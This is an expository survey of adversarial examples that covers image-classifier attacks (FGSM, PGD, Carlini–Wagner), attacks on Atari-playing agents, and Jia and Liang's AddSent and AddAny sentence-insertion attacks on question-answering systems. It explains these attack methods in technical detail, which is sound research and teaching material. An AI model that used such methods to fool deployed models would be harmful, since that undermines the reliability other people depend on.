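# Adversarial examples in images, text and speech, and how they were carried over to reinforcement learning agents

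## What counts as an adversarial example, and how an agent differs from a classifier

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer when the right one is obvious to a person. In the best-known case, an attacker changes the pixels of a panda photograph by tiny amounts, and an image classifier labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers have found the same weakness in spam filters, systems that answer questions about a text, and speech recognisers. They have also found it in agents, which are programs that act step by step, for instance by playing a video game. The first attacks on agents used methods from the work on images. Researchers also kept most of the vocabulary, though some of it fits agents only loosely.

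### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image reaches the classifier as a list of pixel brightnesses, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is a list of 784 numbers. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* how the designer picks a function with adjustable parameters, called a model, and lets an algorithm fit it to examples whose correct outputs people have supplied. In a neural network these parameters are the weights. Because the algorithm sets them, nobody has to write the rule from pixels to labels by hand.

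Fitting requires a measure of error, the loss, written $J(\theta, x, y)$ for weights $\theta$, input $x$ and correct label $y$. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how fast the loss rises as that number grows. Training takes the gradient with respect to the weights and changes them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the model towards an error. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of a picture of an airplane, which the attacker changes slightly in the direction that increases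 the probability of "cat".

### The size of a change

The change an attacker adds is the perturbation, and the largest change the rules allow is the perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$). To compare a change with a budget one needs a norm, a measure of size. Three are common:

- the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number;
- the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes;
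- the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

Different norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, 2.8 in $\ell_2$ and 78.4 in $\ell_1$. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 in all three. An $\ell_\infty$ budget therefore suits an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, and an $\ell_1$ budget suits one who changes a few pixels a lot.

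### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) write that such an attacker typically knows the kind of learning algorithm and the features it uses, but not the training data or the trained weights. A black-box attacker can at most send the model inputs and observe its outputs. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) complains that many papers use "black box" for differing amounts of gray-box access, and asks researchers to specify what access they allow. Biggio and Roli add that an attacker with no knowledge hardly exists. For example, anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and can guess from the task what kind of pictures the designers trained it on.

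Attackers also differ in what they want. An untargeted attack needs only a wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce one output that the attacker has chosen. Goodfellow's example is a face recognition lock. An intruder gains nothing if the system mistakes them for some random stranger; it has to mistake them for a person with access. (Biggio and Roli call these attacks error-generic and error-specific, and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users.)

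### Two definitions

The older definition comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term. They start from an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly, pick some other label $l$, and look for the smallest perturbation $r$ that produces it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

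The final constraint keeps all $m$ pixel values within the range of a real image. By this definition, an adversarial example is the nearest image to $x$ that the classifier labels $l$.

OpenAI's 2017 post dropped the requirement that the change to the input be small. It applies the term "adversarial example" to any image, sentence or signal "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) quote and adopt this definition in *Adversarial Policies*. Their attack on simulated robots would not fit the older definition, because the attacker never edits an input and acts only by controlling an opponent's movements.

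Goodfellow, who coined the term while co-writing the 2013 paper, also prefers the wider definition. He once looked for a strange setting that would fool a vision model and photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, which the model gave the single tag "material". He counts the photograph as an adversarial example even though it was not made by adding a small perturbation $r$ to a clean original. Biggio and Roli, who come from computer security, take a similar view and call the belief that adversarial examples must be minimally perturbed the main misconception about such attacks. A minimal change moves the input only just across the boundary between two labels, so a slight adjustment by the defender would undo it. An attacker with a limit on the size of the change does better to use all of it to cause a confident error. The size of the smallest change that fools a model is still a good measure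 of the model's sensitivity, but for agents the wider definition seems more useful, and it includes small perturbations as a special case. The terminology has not fully settled. Goodfellow wrote in 2018 that the community had no standard definition, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology now publishes its own taxonomy and terminology in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025).

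### Allowed inputs, known answers and errors

Under either definition, a demonstration is convincing only if the attacker is allowed to use the input, the right answer is known, and the model gets it wrong.

The task limits what an attacker can do. A spammer can reword an email, but the email still has to sell something. Someone hiding malicious code in a PDF can easily add objects to the file, but removing them tends to corrupt it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines how researchers choose these limits. Gleave and colleagues cite it for the point that real attackers aren't restricted to small perturbations, and can construct new images or search for ones the model already gets wrong.

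Many experiments use small perturbations because, according to Goodfellow, they make the correct label easy to determine. An altered image comes without a label, and paying people to label every attack is slow. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies. On this reasoning, $\epsilon$ should be as large as possible without changing the true class, whether or not a person can see the change. Goodfellow compares distances between handwritten digits, excluding 1s. In $\ell_2$, the closest pair from different classes, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart, but a 4 with uniform noise of up to 0.3 per pixel is 4.8 from its original and is still a 4. An $\ell_2$ budget large enough to allow the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn one digit into another. In $\ell_\infty$ the order is reversed, with the noise at 0.3 and digits of different classes at least 0.76 apart.

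In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7. In one version, the altered image only weakly resembled a 7, so the classifier was plainly wrong. In another, they added a term that drew the image towards genuine 7s, and the result looked something like a mixture of the two digits. This second image is a borderline case because its correct label is unclear, which makes it hard to say that the classifier erred.

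Goodfellow points out that an adversarial example is intended to cause an error but causes one only if the attack succeeds. If only successful attacks counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare two defences. He also measures error against the truth, and treats human judgement as only the best available approximation to it because people fall for optical illusions too.

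### Notions that are easy to confuse with it

An adversarial change is designed to cause an error, unlike random noise. Szegedy and colleagues found that digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them were still labeled correctly about half the time, while adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Distribution shift means that the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training data. This can happen without an attacker, as when phone users take odd photographs. An attacker causes a shift that depends on the model, and can find one failing input and send it repeatedly, so a low average error rate offers little protection. Gleave and colleagues tested whether their robots were losing merely because the opponent looked unfamiliar. In a game where one robot tries to run past another, opponents that moved at random or lay limp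 won less than 1% of the time, compared with 86% for the trained attacker. The difference was less clear in their penalty shootout, where these untrained opponents won 30% to 50% of games against some victims.

An adversarial example is used against a model that has already been trained. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a weakness during training and later triggers it with an input, such as a stop sign with a particular mark on it.

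Generative adversarial networks are a method for producing realistic data, in which one network generates samples and a second learns to tell them from real ones. They share only the word "adversarial" with adversarial examples. An attacker could use such a generator as a tool, but its ordinary purpose doesn't require any deployed model to fail.

### An agent that plays Pong

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents playing four Atari games, including Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball across the screen. The state of a Pong game consists of the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's velocity and the score. Instead of the state, the agent receives an observation, which is the last four screen images in greyscale, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. A single image would not show which way the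 ball is moving. An action is a joystick move such as up or down. The policy, here a neural network, turns each observation into an action or a probability for each action.

Pong pays a reward of 1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Many algorithms maximise a discounted version, $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and a factor $\gamma$ a little below 1 makes early rewards count for more. The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. When the ball is dropping towards the bottom corner, "down" has a higher Q-value than "up". Huang and colleagues trained their agents with three algorithms:

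- deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the Q-value of every action and take the action with the highest;
- trust region policy optimization (TRPO) adjusts the policy directly, and limits how far each update can move it;
- asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) trains a policy together with a second estimate of how good each state is, using many copies of the game in parallel.

The methods of image attacks carry over to agents with little change, because an observation is much like an image and choosing a joystick move is much like choosing a label. It is harder to define an error, because Pong screens don't come labeled with the correct move, so the attacker has no $y$ to put into the loss. Huang and colleagues used the agent's own preferred action instead, assuming that a trained agent plays well. This substitute would be doubtful for a poor player, since driving it away from its preferred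 moves might sometimes improve its game.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, remark that classification is stateless, so a mistake about one email has no effect on the next. A Pong agent that moves its paddle the wrong way, however, sees a different screen afterwards and has to play on from there. The effect of the mistake depends on its timing, since a wrong move may do no harm while the ball is travelling away but loses a point just before the ball arrives. Counting wrong actions is therefore a poor measure of harm, and researchers usually report how far the return falls.

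The budget, which limits the size of the perturbation, also serves a somewhat different purpose for an agent. For an image, a small budget keeps the correct label the same. Altering what a Pong agent sees does not move the ball, so the best move in the true state stays the same however large the perturbation. But a large enough perturbation could hide the ball, and then no policy could be expected to do well, so the attack needs a size limit to remain a test of the policy. Gleave and colleagues argue that attackers outside the laboratory can seldom edit an agent's observations at all. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels in its camera image.

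### The order of events

People were evading classifiers long before the term "adversarial example" existed. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer takes a penalty for each change to a message and gains if the message gets through. Their "minimum cost camouflage" is the altered message with the smallest total penalty that the filter passes as innocent, which is close in form to the 2013 definition of an adversarial example. They assumed a spammer who knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), where the attacker only sends test messages and watches which ones the filter blocks. They tested two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and gave the attacker a list of 1,000 common words. The median disguise took 34 word changes for one filter and 12 for the other, after roughly 25,000 and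 10,000 queries. Those medians exclude the runs, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the total, in which the search never found a starting point.

These were linear filters, which add up a fixed weight for each word, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be safer. According to Biggio and Roli, the designers of one PDF malware detector reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack had succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files. That attack was not designed for nonlinear models, but Biggio, Corona and colleagues built one that was in the same year, using the model's gradient. Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious PDF was almost always enough to evade a linear detector, and the attack also evaded nonlinear detectors. Neural networks seemed more robust at first, because their gradient was close to zero for most malicious files and the search stalled. The search made progress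 once the attackers also made the file more similar to legitimate ones.

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in December 2013. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and expected that changing the label a network gave a picture would require visible changes to the picture.

The attacks on agents followed between January and May 2017. The first was a report from the University of Nevada, Reno, on attacks during an agent's training. In February, Huang and colleagues published attacks on agents that had finished training. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) applied the idea to question answering that July, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published their targeted attack on speech recognition in January 2018. The text and speech papers therefore came too late to influence the first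 attacks on agents. They still matter to the study of agents because they are evidence that the weakness is not peculiar to images, and because some later attacks on agents resemble them more than they resemble the image work.

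## Small changes to an image that change its label

Researchers worked out most of their attack methods on image classifiers before anyone tried them on agents. The weakness they found there is oversensitivity, which means that a model changes its output although the meaning of the input has not changed. Most work on images uses a small norm as a substitute for unchanged meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the definition out. Take an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly. The classifier is oversensitive at $x$ if there is another image $x^*$ with

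$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|x^*-x\| \le \epsilon.$$

The definition assumes that no change within the budget $\epsilon$ alters the true label. This is safe for very small budgets, but later experiments showed that it is not safe for some budgets researchers commonly use.

### Searching for the nearest wrong image

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the classifier give a chosen label $l$ while every pixel stays in range. This is hard to solve directly, because a label is all or nothing. While the classifier still answers "school bus", its label gives no hint of which pixels to change to get "ostrich". They therefore replaced the requirement with a penalty:

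$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The loss falls as the network gives more probability to $l$, and the constant $c$ sets the price of changing the image. If $c$ is too high, $r$ stays close to zero and the label does not change. If it is too low, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than it has to. They solved the problem for a series of values of $c$, a procedure called a line search, to find the point where the attack only just works. (The paper asks for the smallest $c$ that works. This looks like a slip, since $c$ multiplies the size of the change and the closest image should come from the largest.)

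For each value of $c$ they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The box constraint keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. The method would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped. Because a neural network's loss is not convex, the method finds a misclassified image close to the original, but not necessarily the closest one.

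The attack worked on every sample tested, for every network studied. One of these networks was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. The attack altered 64 photographs so that AlexNet labeled all of them "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.006508. Distortion is the root mean square change per pixel, so on the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, the typical change was less than two steps.

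They also attacked six models trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and measured the average distortion that reduced accuracy to zero.

| Model | Error on ordinary test digits | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, very strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
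| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

High accuracy did not protect models against adversarial examples. The model that was hardest to fool was also the least accurate at classifying digits, and the two most accurate networks were among the easiest to fool.

Random noise caused far fewer errors than the adversarial changes did. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the two networks with hidden layers, although it was larger than the adversarial distortion for those networks. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but 51% of them were still labeled correctly. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size. Some of the adversarial images also fooled networks that the attack had not used.

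### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS was too slow for uses that need large numbers of adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They derived it from a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w^\top x$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score to

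$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta.$$

Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most $\epsilon$. The score rises most if the attacker adds $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative, which gives the perturbation $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. With $n$ features and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score then rises by $\epsilon m n$. The $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation is $\epsilon$ no matter how many features there are, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to $n$.

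For example, if an image has 10,000 features, every weight is 0.01 in size, and $\epsilon = 0.01$, each feature can move the score by $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of these contributions cancel out, and the score typically moves by about $0.0001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. If the signs match the weights, the contributions add up, and the score moves by $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$. The two perturbations are the same size in every norm, but the second has about 100 times the effect.

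A neural network is not linear, but its loss is close to linear for small enough changes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input can then take the place of the weights:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right).$$

The attacker needs only one gradient and can compute it quickly with backpropagation, the procedure used in training. In a targeted attack, the attacker moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the loss for the chosen label.

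With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, $\epsilon = 0.1$ raised the error rate of a similar network to 87.15%, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues also used FGSM to make the well-known panda image, with $\epsilon = 0.007$, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record.

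People can see a change of 0.25 to the pixels of a digit. Goodfellow and colleagues defend a change of this size because each MNIST pixel essentially means "ink" or "no ink", and people can still easily read the altered digits. The digit results therefore show oversensitivity to visible changes that don't matter, unlike the panda example, where people can't see the change.

### Several steps

The gradient describes the loss only near the starting image. After a full step of $\epsilon$ the slopes may be quite different, and some pixels may have moved the wrong way. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took several smaller steps and computed a new gradient after each one. Madry and colleagues (2017) popularised the version now called projected gradient descent (PGD), which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*,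 write as

$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\right)\right).$$

The attack starts from a random perturbation $\delta^0$ within the budget $\epsilon$. Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$, and the projection then cuts any pixel's total change above $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues use a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. They take 10 steps to make attacks for training and 40 to evaluate their scaling experiments.

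How much the extra steps help depends on the attacker's goal. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared one-step and multi-step attacks on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and let $\epsilon$ grow as large as each attack needed. When any wrong label would do, both attacks always succeeded, with an average $\epsilon$ of only 0.004. When the target label was picked at random, the one-step attack succeeded on 2% of images and the multi-step attack on 99%.

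### A loss that stops at zero

FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for the most damaging change within it. Carlini and Wagner's own attack returns to the older problem of finding the closest image with a chosen label $t$. In its $\ell_2$ version, they minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, before the final layer turns the scores into probabilities. While another label has the highest score, $g$ equals its lead over the target label. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa = 0$ for their main attacks, so $g$ reaches its minimum of zero as soon as the target ties for the highest score. After that, the search can improve the total only by making the change smaller. A larger $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the target leads by that margin, which is useful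 to an attacker who wants a confident error.

The usual training loss keeps falling as confidence rises, so part of the search goes toward raising confidence beyond what the attacker needs. In a comparison on MNIST with random targets, this loss led to average distortions about a quarter larger. Losses built directly on the target's probability need an enormous constant $c$ to get the search started, because near the original image that probability is almost zero and hardly responds to small changes. The same $c$ is then far too large for the rest of the search. For one such loss, the best value of $c$ averaged a million.

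Carlini and Wagner keep each pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$ and searching over $w_i$, instead of forcing pixels back into range. They also round the result to whole brightness steps. Many earlier attacks ignored this rounding, which can undo a change of only a step or two.

The attack has three versions, one each for $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ and the number of pixels changed. All three succeeded on every image in the main tests. The $\ell_2$ and pixel-counting versions needed between a tenth and half as much distortion as the best earlier attacks. On Inception v3, the $\ell_\infty$ version needed an average distortion of 0.004 (about one brightness step per pixel) for the easiest target labels and 0.01 for the hardest. All of these methods were public before the first attacks on agents, except the one in Madry and colleagues' paper, which appeared in June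 2017.

### When a small change alters the true label

Researchers often test MNIST models with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a change of this size can alter the true label. The nearest 5 in the data set may be far from a given 3, but a person can draw a 5 that is closer to it.

They wrote a program that takes a digit, finds one of another class, and rotates and shifts the second to match the first as closely as possible. The program then changes the first digit to look more like the second, by as much as $\epsilon$ allows. They showed the results to 40 people and counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label, which happened for 21% of the images at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 37% at $\epsilon = 0.4$. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and at $\epsilon = 0.4$ the raters gave new labels to 88% of them.

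A classifier that keeps its old label on such images makes the opposite mistake, overstability, which means treating two inputs as equivalent although their meaning differs. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 would alter its label. The proof was correct, but it also covered changes that made the original label wrong. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

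A better measure of distance would avoid the problem, but finding one is hard. An ideal measure would always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues point out that anyone with such a measure could classify any image by finding its nearest labeled neighbour, so building the measure is as hard as the classification task itself.

Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar problem in CIFAR-10 at the common budget of 8/255. They collected the 2,629 altered pictures that fooled their best model, which was trained to resist attacks, and asked three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 to label them. They judged that 727 no longer fitted the original label. Some showed no clear object, and others seemed to show an object of a different class. The panel was very small and not independent, so the exact share is uncertain, but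 every human rater's accuracy was at least 21 percentage points lower on the altered pictures than on the originals.

The effect of a small change on people's judgements also depends on which network the attacker uses to compute it. According to *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), small changes computed with ordinary networks leave those judgements stable, while changes of similar size computed with networks trained to resist attacks strongly disrupt them. A limit on the size of changes that was low enough for testing ordinary networks may therefore be too high for testing resistant ones.

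These results cast doubt on tests that allow larger changes to an image, because the old label is not always right after the change. They don't undermine the original finding, since the changes to the "ostrich" photographs were tiny and nobody would say the photographs showed ostriches.

### Attackers who need no small change

Gilmer and colleagues argue that small norms also describe poorly what attackers do. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and could not find one.

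They also tested a well-known MNIST model that had withstood many attempts to break it within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3. When they altered only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. They then drew a line across each digit at a random angle, without using the model's weights, and typically needed about six tries to cause an error. People could still read the digits in both cases.

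Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with the others' claim that a defence which causes more errors on ordinary images should make a model easier to attack. He argued that the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He also defended research on small norms as basic research. He and his colleagues had originally intended the norm limit as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues say that so far it has not. Research on small norms therefore seems easier to justify as a way to study what networks have learned than as a model of real attacks.

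### Whether people are fooled too

People looking at an altered photograph usually see the original object and perhaps some noise. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether this still holds when people have very little time. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does, then computed perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The perturbations could change each pixel by at most 32 of 255 brightness steps, which is visible but usually leaves the object clear to someone with time to look. They then showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

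To check whether the perturbation simply made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also tested a control in which they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the real attack than with the control. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, people might have to label an airplane altered towards "dog" as either "cat" or "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance, which reduced visibility alone would not explain.

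In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), many of the same researchers removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. The limit on each pixel's change ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and each of the three experiments had nearly 400 participants. Choices leaned by about 3 to 7 percentage points towards the version that the networks scored higher for the named class. The effect was consistent but small, and it appeared in a forced choice between nearly identical pictures, so it doesn't mean that people mistook the object for a cat.

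Other studies used more visible patterns and disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that participants could predict the labels machines would give, even for pictures resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour, and to the small number of answers participants could choose from. Agreement fell to near chance when those factors were controlled. People seem to pick up some of the same signals as networks, but give them much less weight when the real object is clearly visible.

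### Attacks in 2026

The early methods are still in use. *Evasion Attacks* (October 2026) describes FGSM as an important baseline for teaching and simple benchmarks, and PGD as a stronger test that usually exposes worse weaknesses. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (November 2026) reports that attacks on image classifiers have moved towards stealthier and more practical black-box methods. Some of these query the model repeatedly and can get past attack detectors. The survey also covers attacks that alter an image's geometry instead of its pixel intensities, and single perturbations that work on a wide range of images.

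## Added sentences that mislead a reading system but not a person

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly without changing what a picture means. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, and replacing even one can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Gradients are also less useful for text, because they show how to shift the numbers that represent a word inside a network, but the shifted numbers rarely match those of a real word. Jia and Liang therefore looked for a different weakness when they attacked systems that answer questions about a text.

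They used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The system has to find the stretch of words in the paragraph that answers each question. Researchers score the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. The best system at the time scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so machines appeared to read almost as well as people.

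### Overstability and valid attacks

Jia and Liang illustrate the weakness with two sentences, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The sentences share most of their words but are about different people and years. A system that treats them as equivalent is overstable, whereas the image classifier that output "ostrich" was oversensitive.

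If one compares the whole paragraph before and after an attack, the error looks like oversensitivity, because the system's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. "Overstability" describes the cause of the error, the system's failure to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

An adversary $A$ takes a paragraph $p$, a question $q$ and the correct answer $a$, and returns altered versions $p'$, $q'$ and $a'$. Jia and Liang set two conditions. The result must be valid, meaning that a person would judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$. It must also be close to the original in some sense, which they leave open. The system's adversarial accuracy is then its average score on the altered examples:

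$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\,f\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of test examples, $f$ is the system and $v$ is the F1 score. All of their attacks add some text $s$ to the end of the paragraph and leave the question and answer alone. Such an example is valid as long as $s$ does not contradict the correct answer. They avoided the middle of the paragraph because an extra sentence there could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

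### How AddSent builds a sentence

Their main attack, AddSent, has four steps. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
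2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as people and dates, and gave each a fixed fake answer. Here it is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence's grammar and wording. Three others then remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.

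AddSent runs the system on each remaining version, up to five, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If no version remains, it returns the original paragraph.

Jia and Liang checked 100 of the sentences that had fooled one system. Only one could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had minor grammar errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

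### Attacks with more or less access to the system

AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random. It needs no access to the system at all, not even to its answers.

AddAny searches for any ten words that cause an error, whether or not they are grammatical. It starts with ten random words from a list of 1,000 common ones and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1, which is the average score over all the answers the system considers, weighted by their probabilities. The search uses expected F1 because changing a single word often leaves the final answer the same, so the attacker needs to see the probabilities as well as the answer. The search makes up to six passes, adds four new random starts if three passes have failed, and can take thousands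 of queries for one example. The resulting sentences are gibberish, and in 100 successful attacks Jia and Liang found none that contradicted the real answer. AddCommon works in the same way but cannot use words from the question unless they are on the common list.

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on four systems, using 1,000 random examples from SQuAD's development set because the test set is not public.

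| Attack | What the attacker needs from the system | Average F1 of the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | Answers to a few queries | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Probabilities, many queries | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Probabilities, many queries | 6.7 |

They then ran AddSent on twelve more systems that they had not used in designing it. Across all sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the most robust system scored 46.6. Sentences chosen to fool one system also lowered the scores of others.

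### Whether people are misled too

Jia and Liang gave the same examples to crowdworkers, had three people answer each question and took the majority vote. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

The AddSent figure understates how well people do. AddSent counts only the worst result from up to five versions of a paragraph, and a different group of people may make mistakes on each version for reasons unrelated to the added sentence. If each group erred at random on 5% of questions, at least one of five groups would err on about 23% of them. AddOneSent shows a single version, so ordinary mistakes count only once, which makes it the fair basis for comparison. On AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen systems lost about 29 on average.

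When AddSent made one of the four main systems fail on a question it had previously answered correctly, the new answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for people. One question asked how Kenya curbs corruption. The added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the system answered "corruption".

Systems also seem to rely on word matching when they resist the attack. For one system, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. It also did better on short questions, perhaps because changing one word of a short question leaves the added sentence with few words in common with it, while a long question still shares many.

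Later networks resist the attack better, but not fully. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested ELECTRA-base, a network trained on large amounts of general text and then on SQuAD. AddSent reduced its share of exactly correct answers from 85.5% to 68.9%. Training on such attacks can improve scores further, but Jia and Liang found that a slightly altered attack undid most of the gain.

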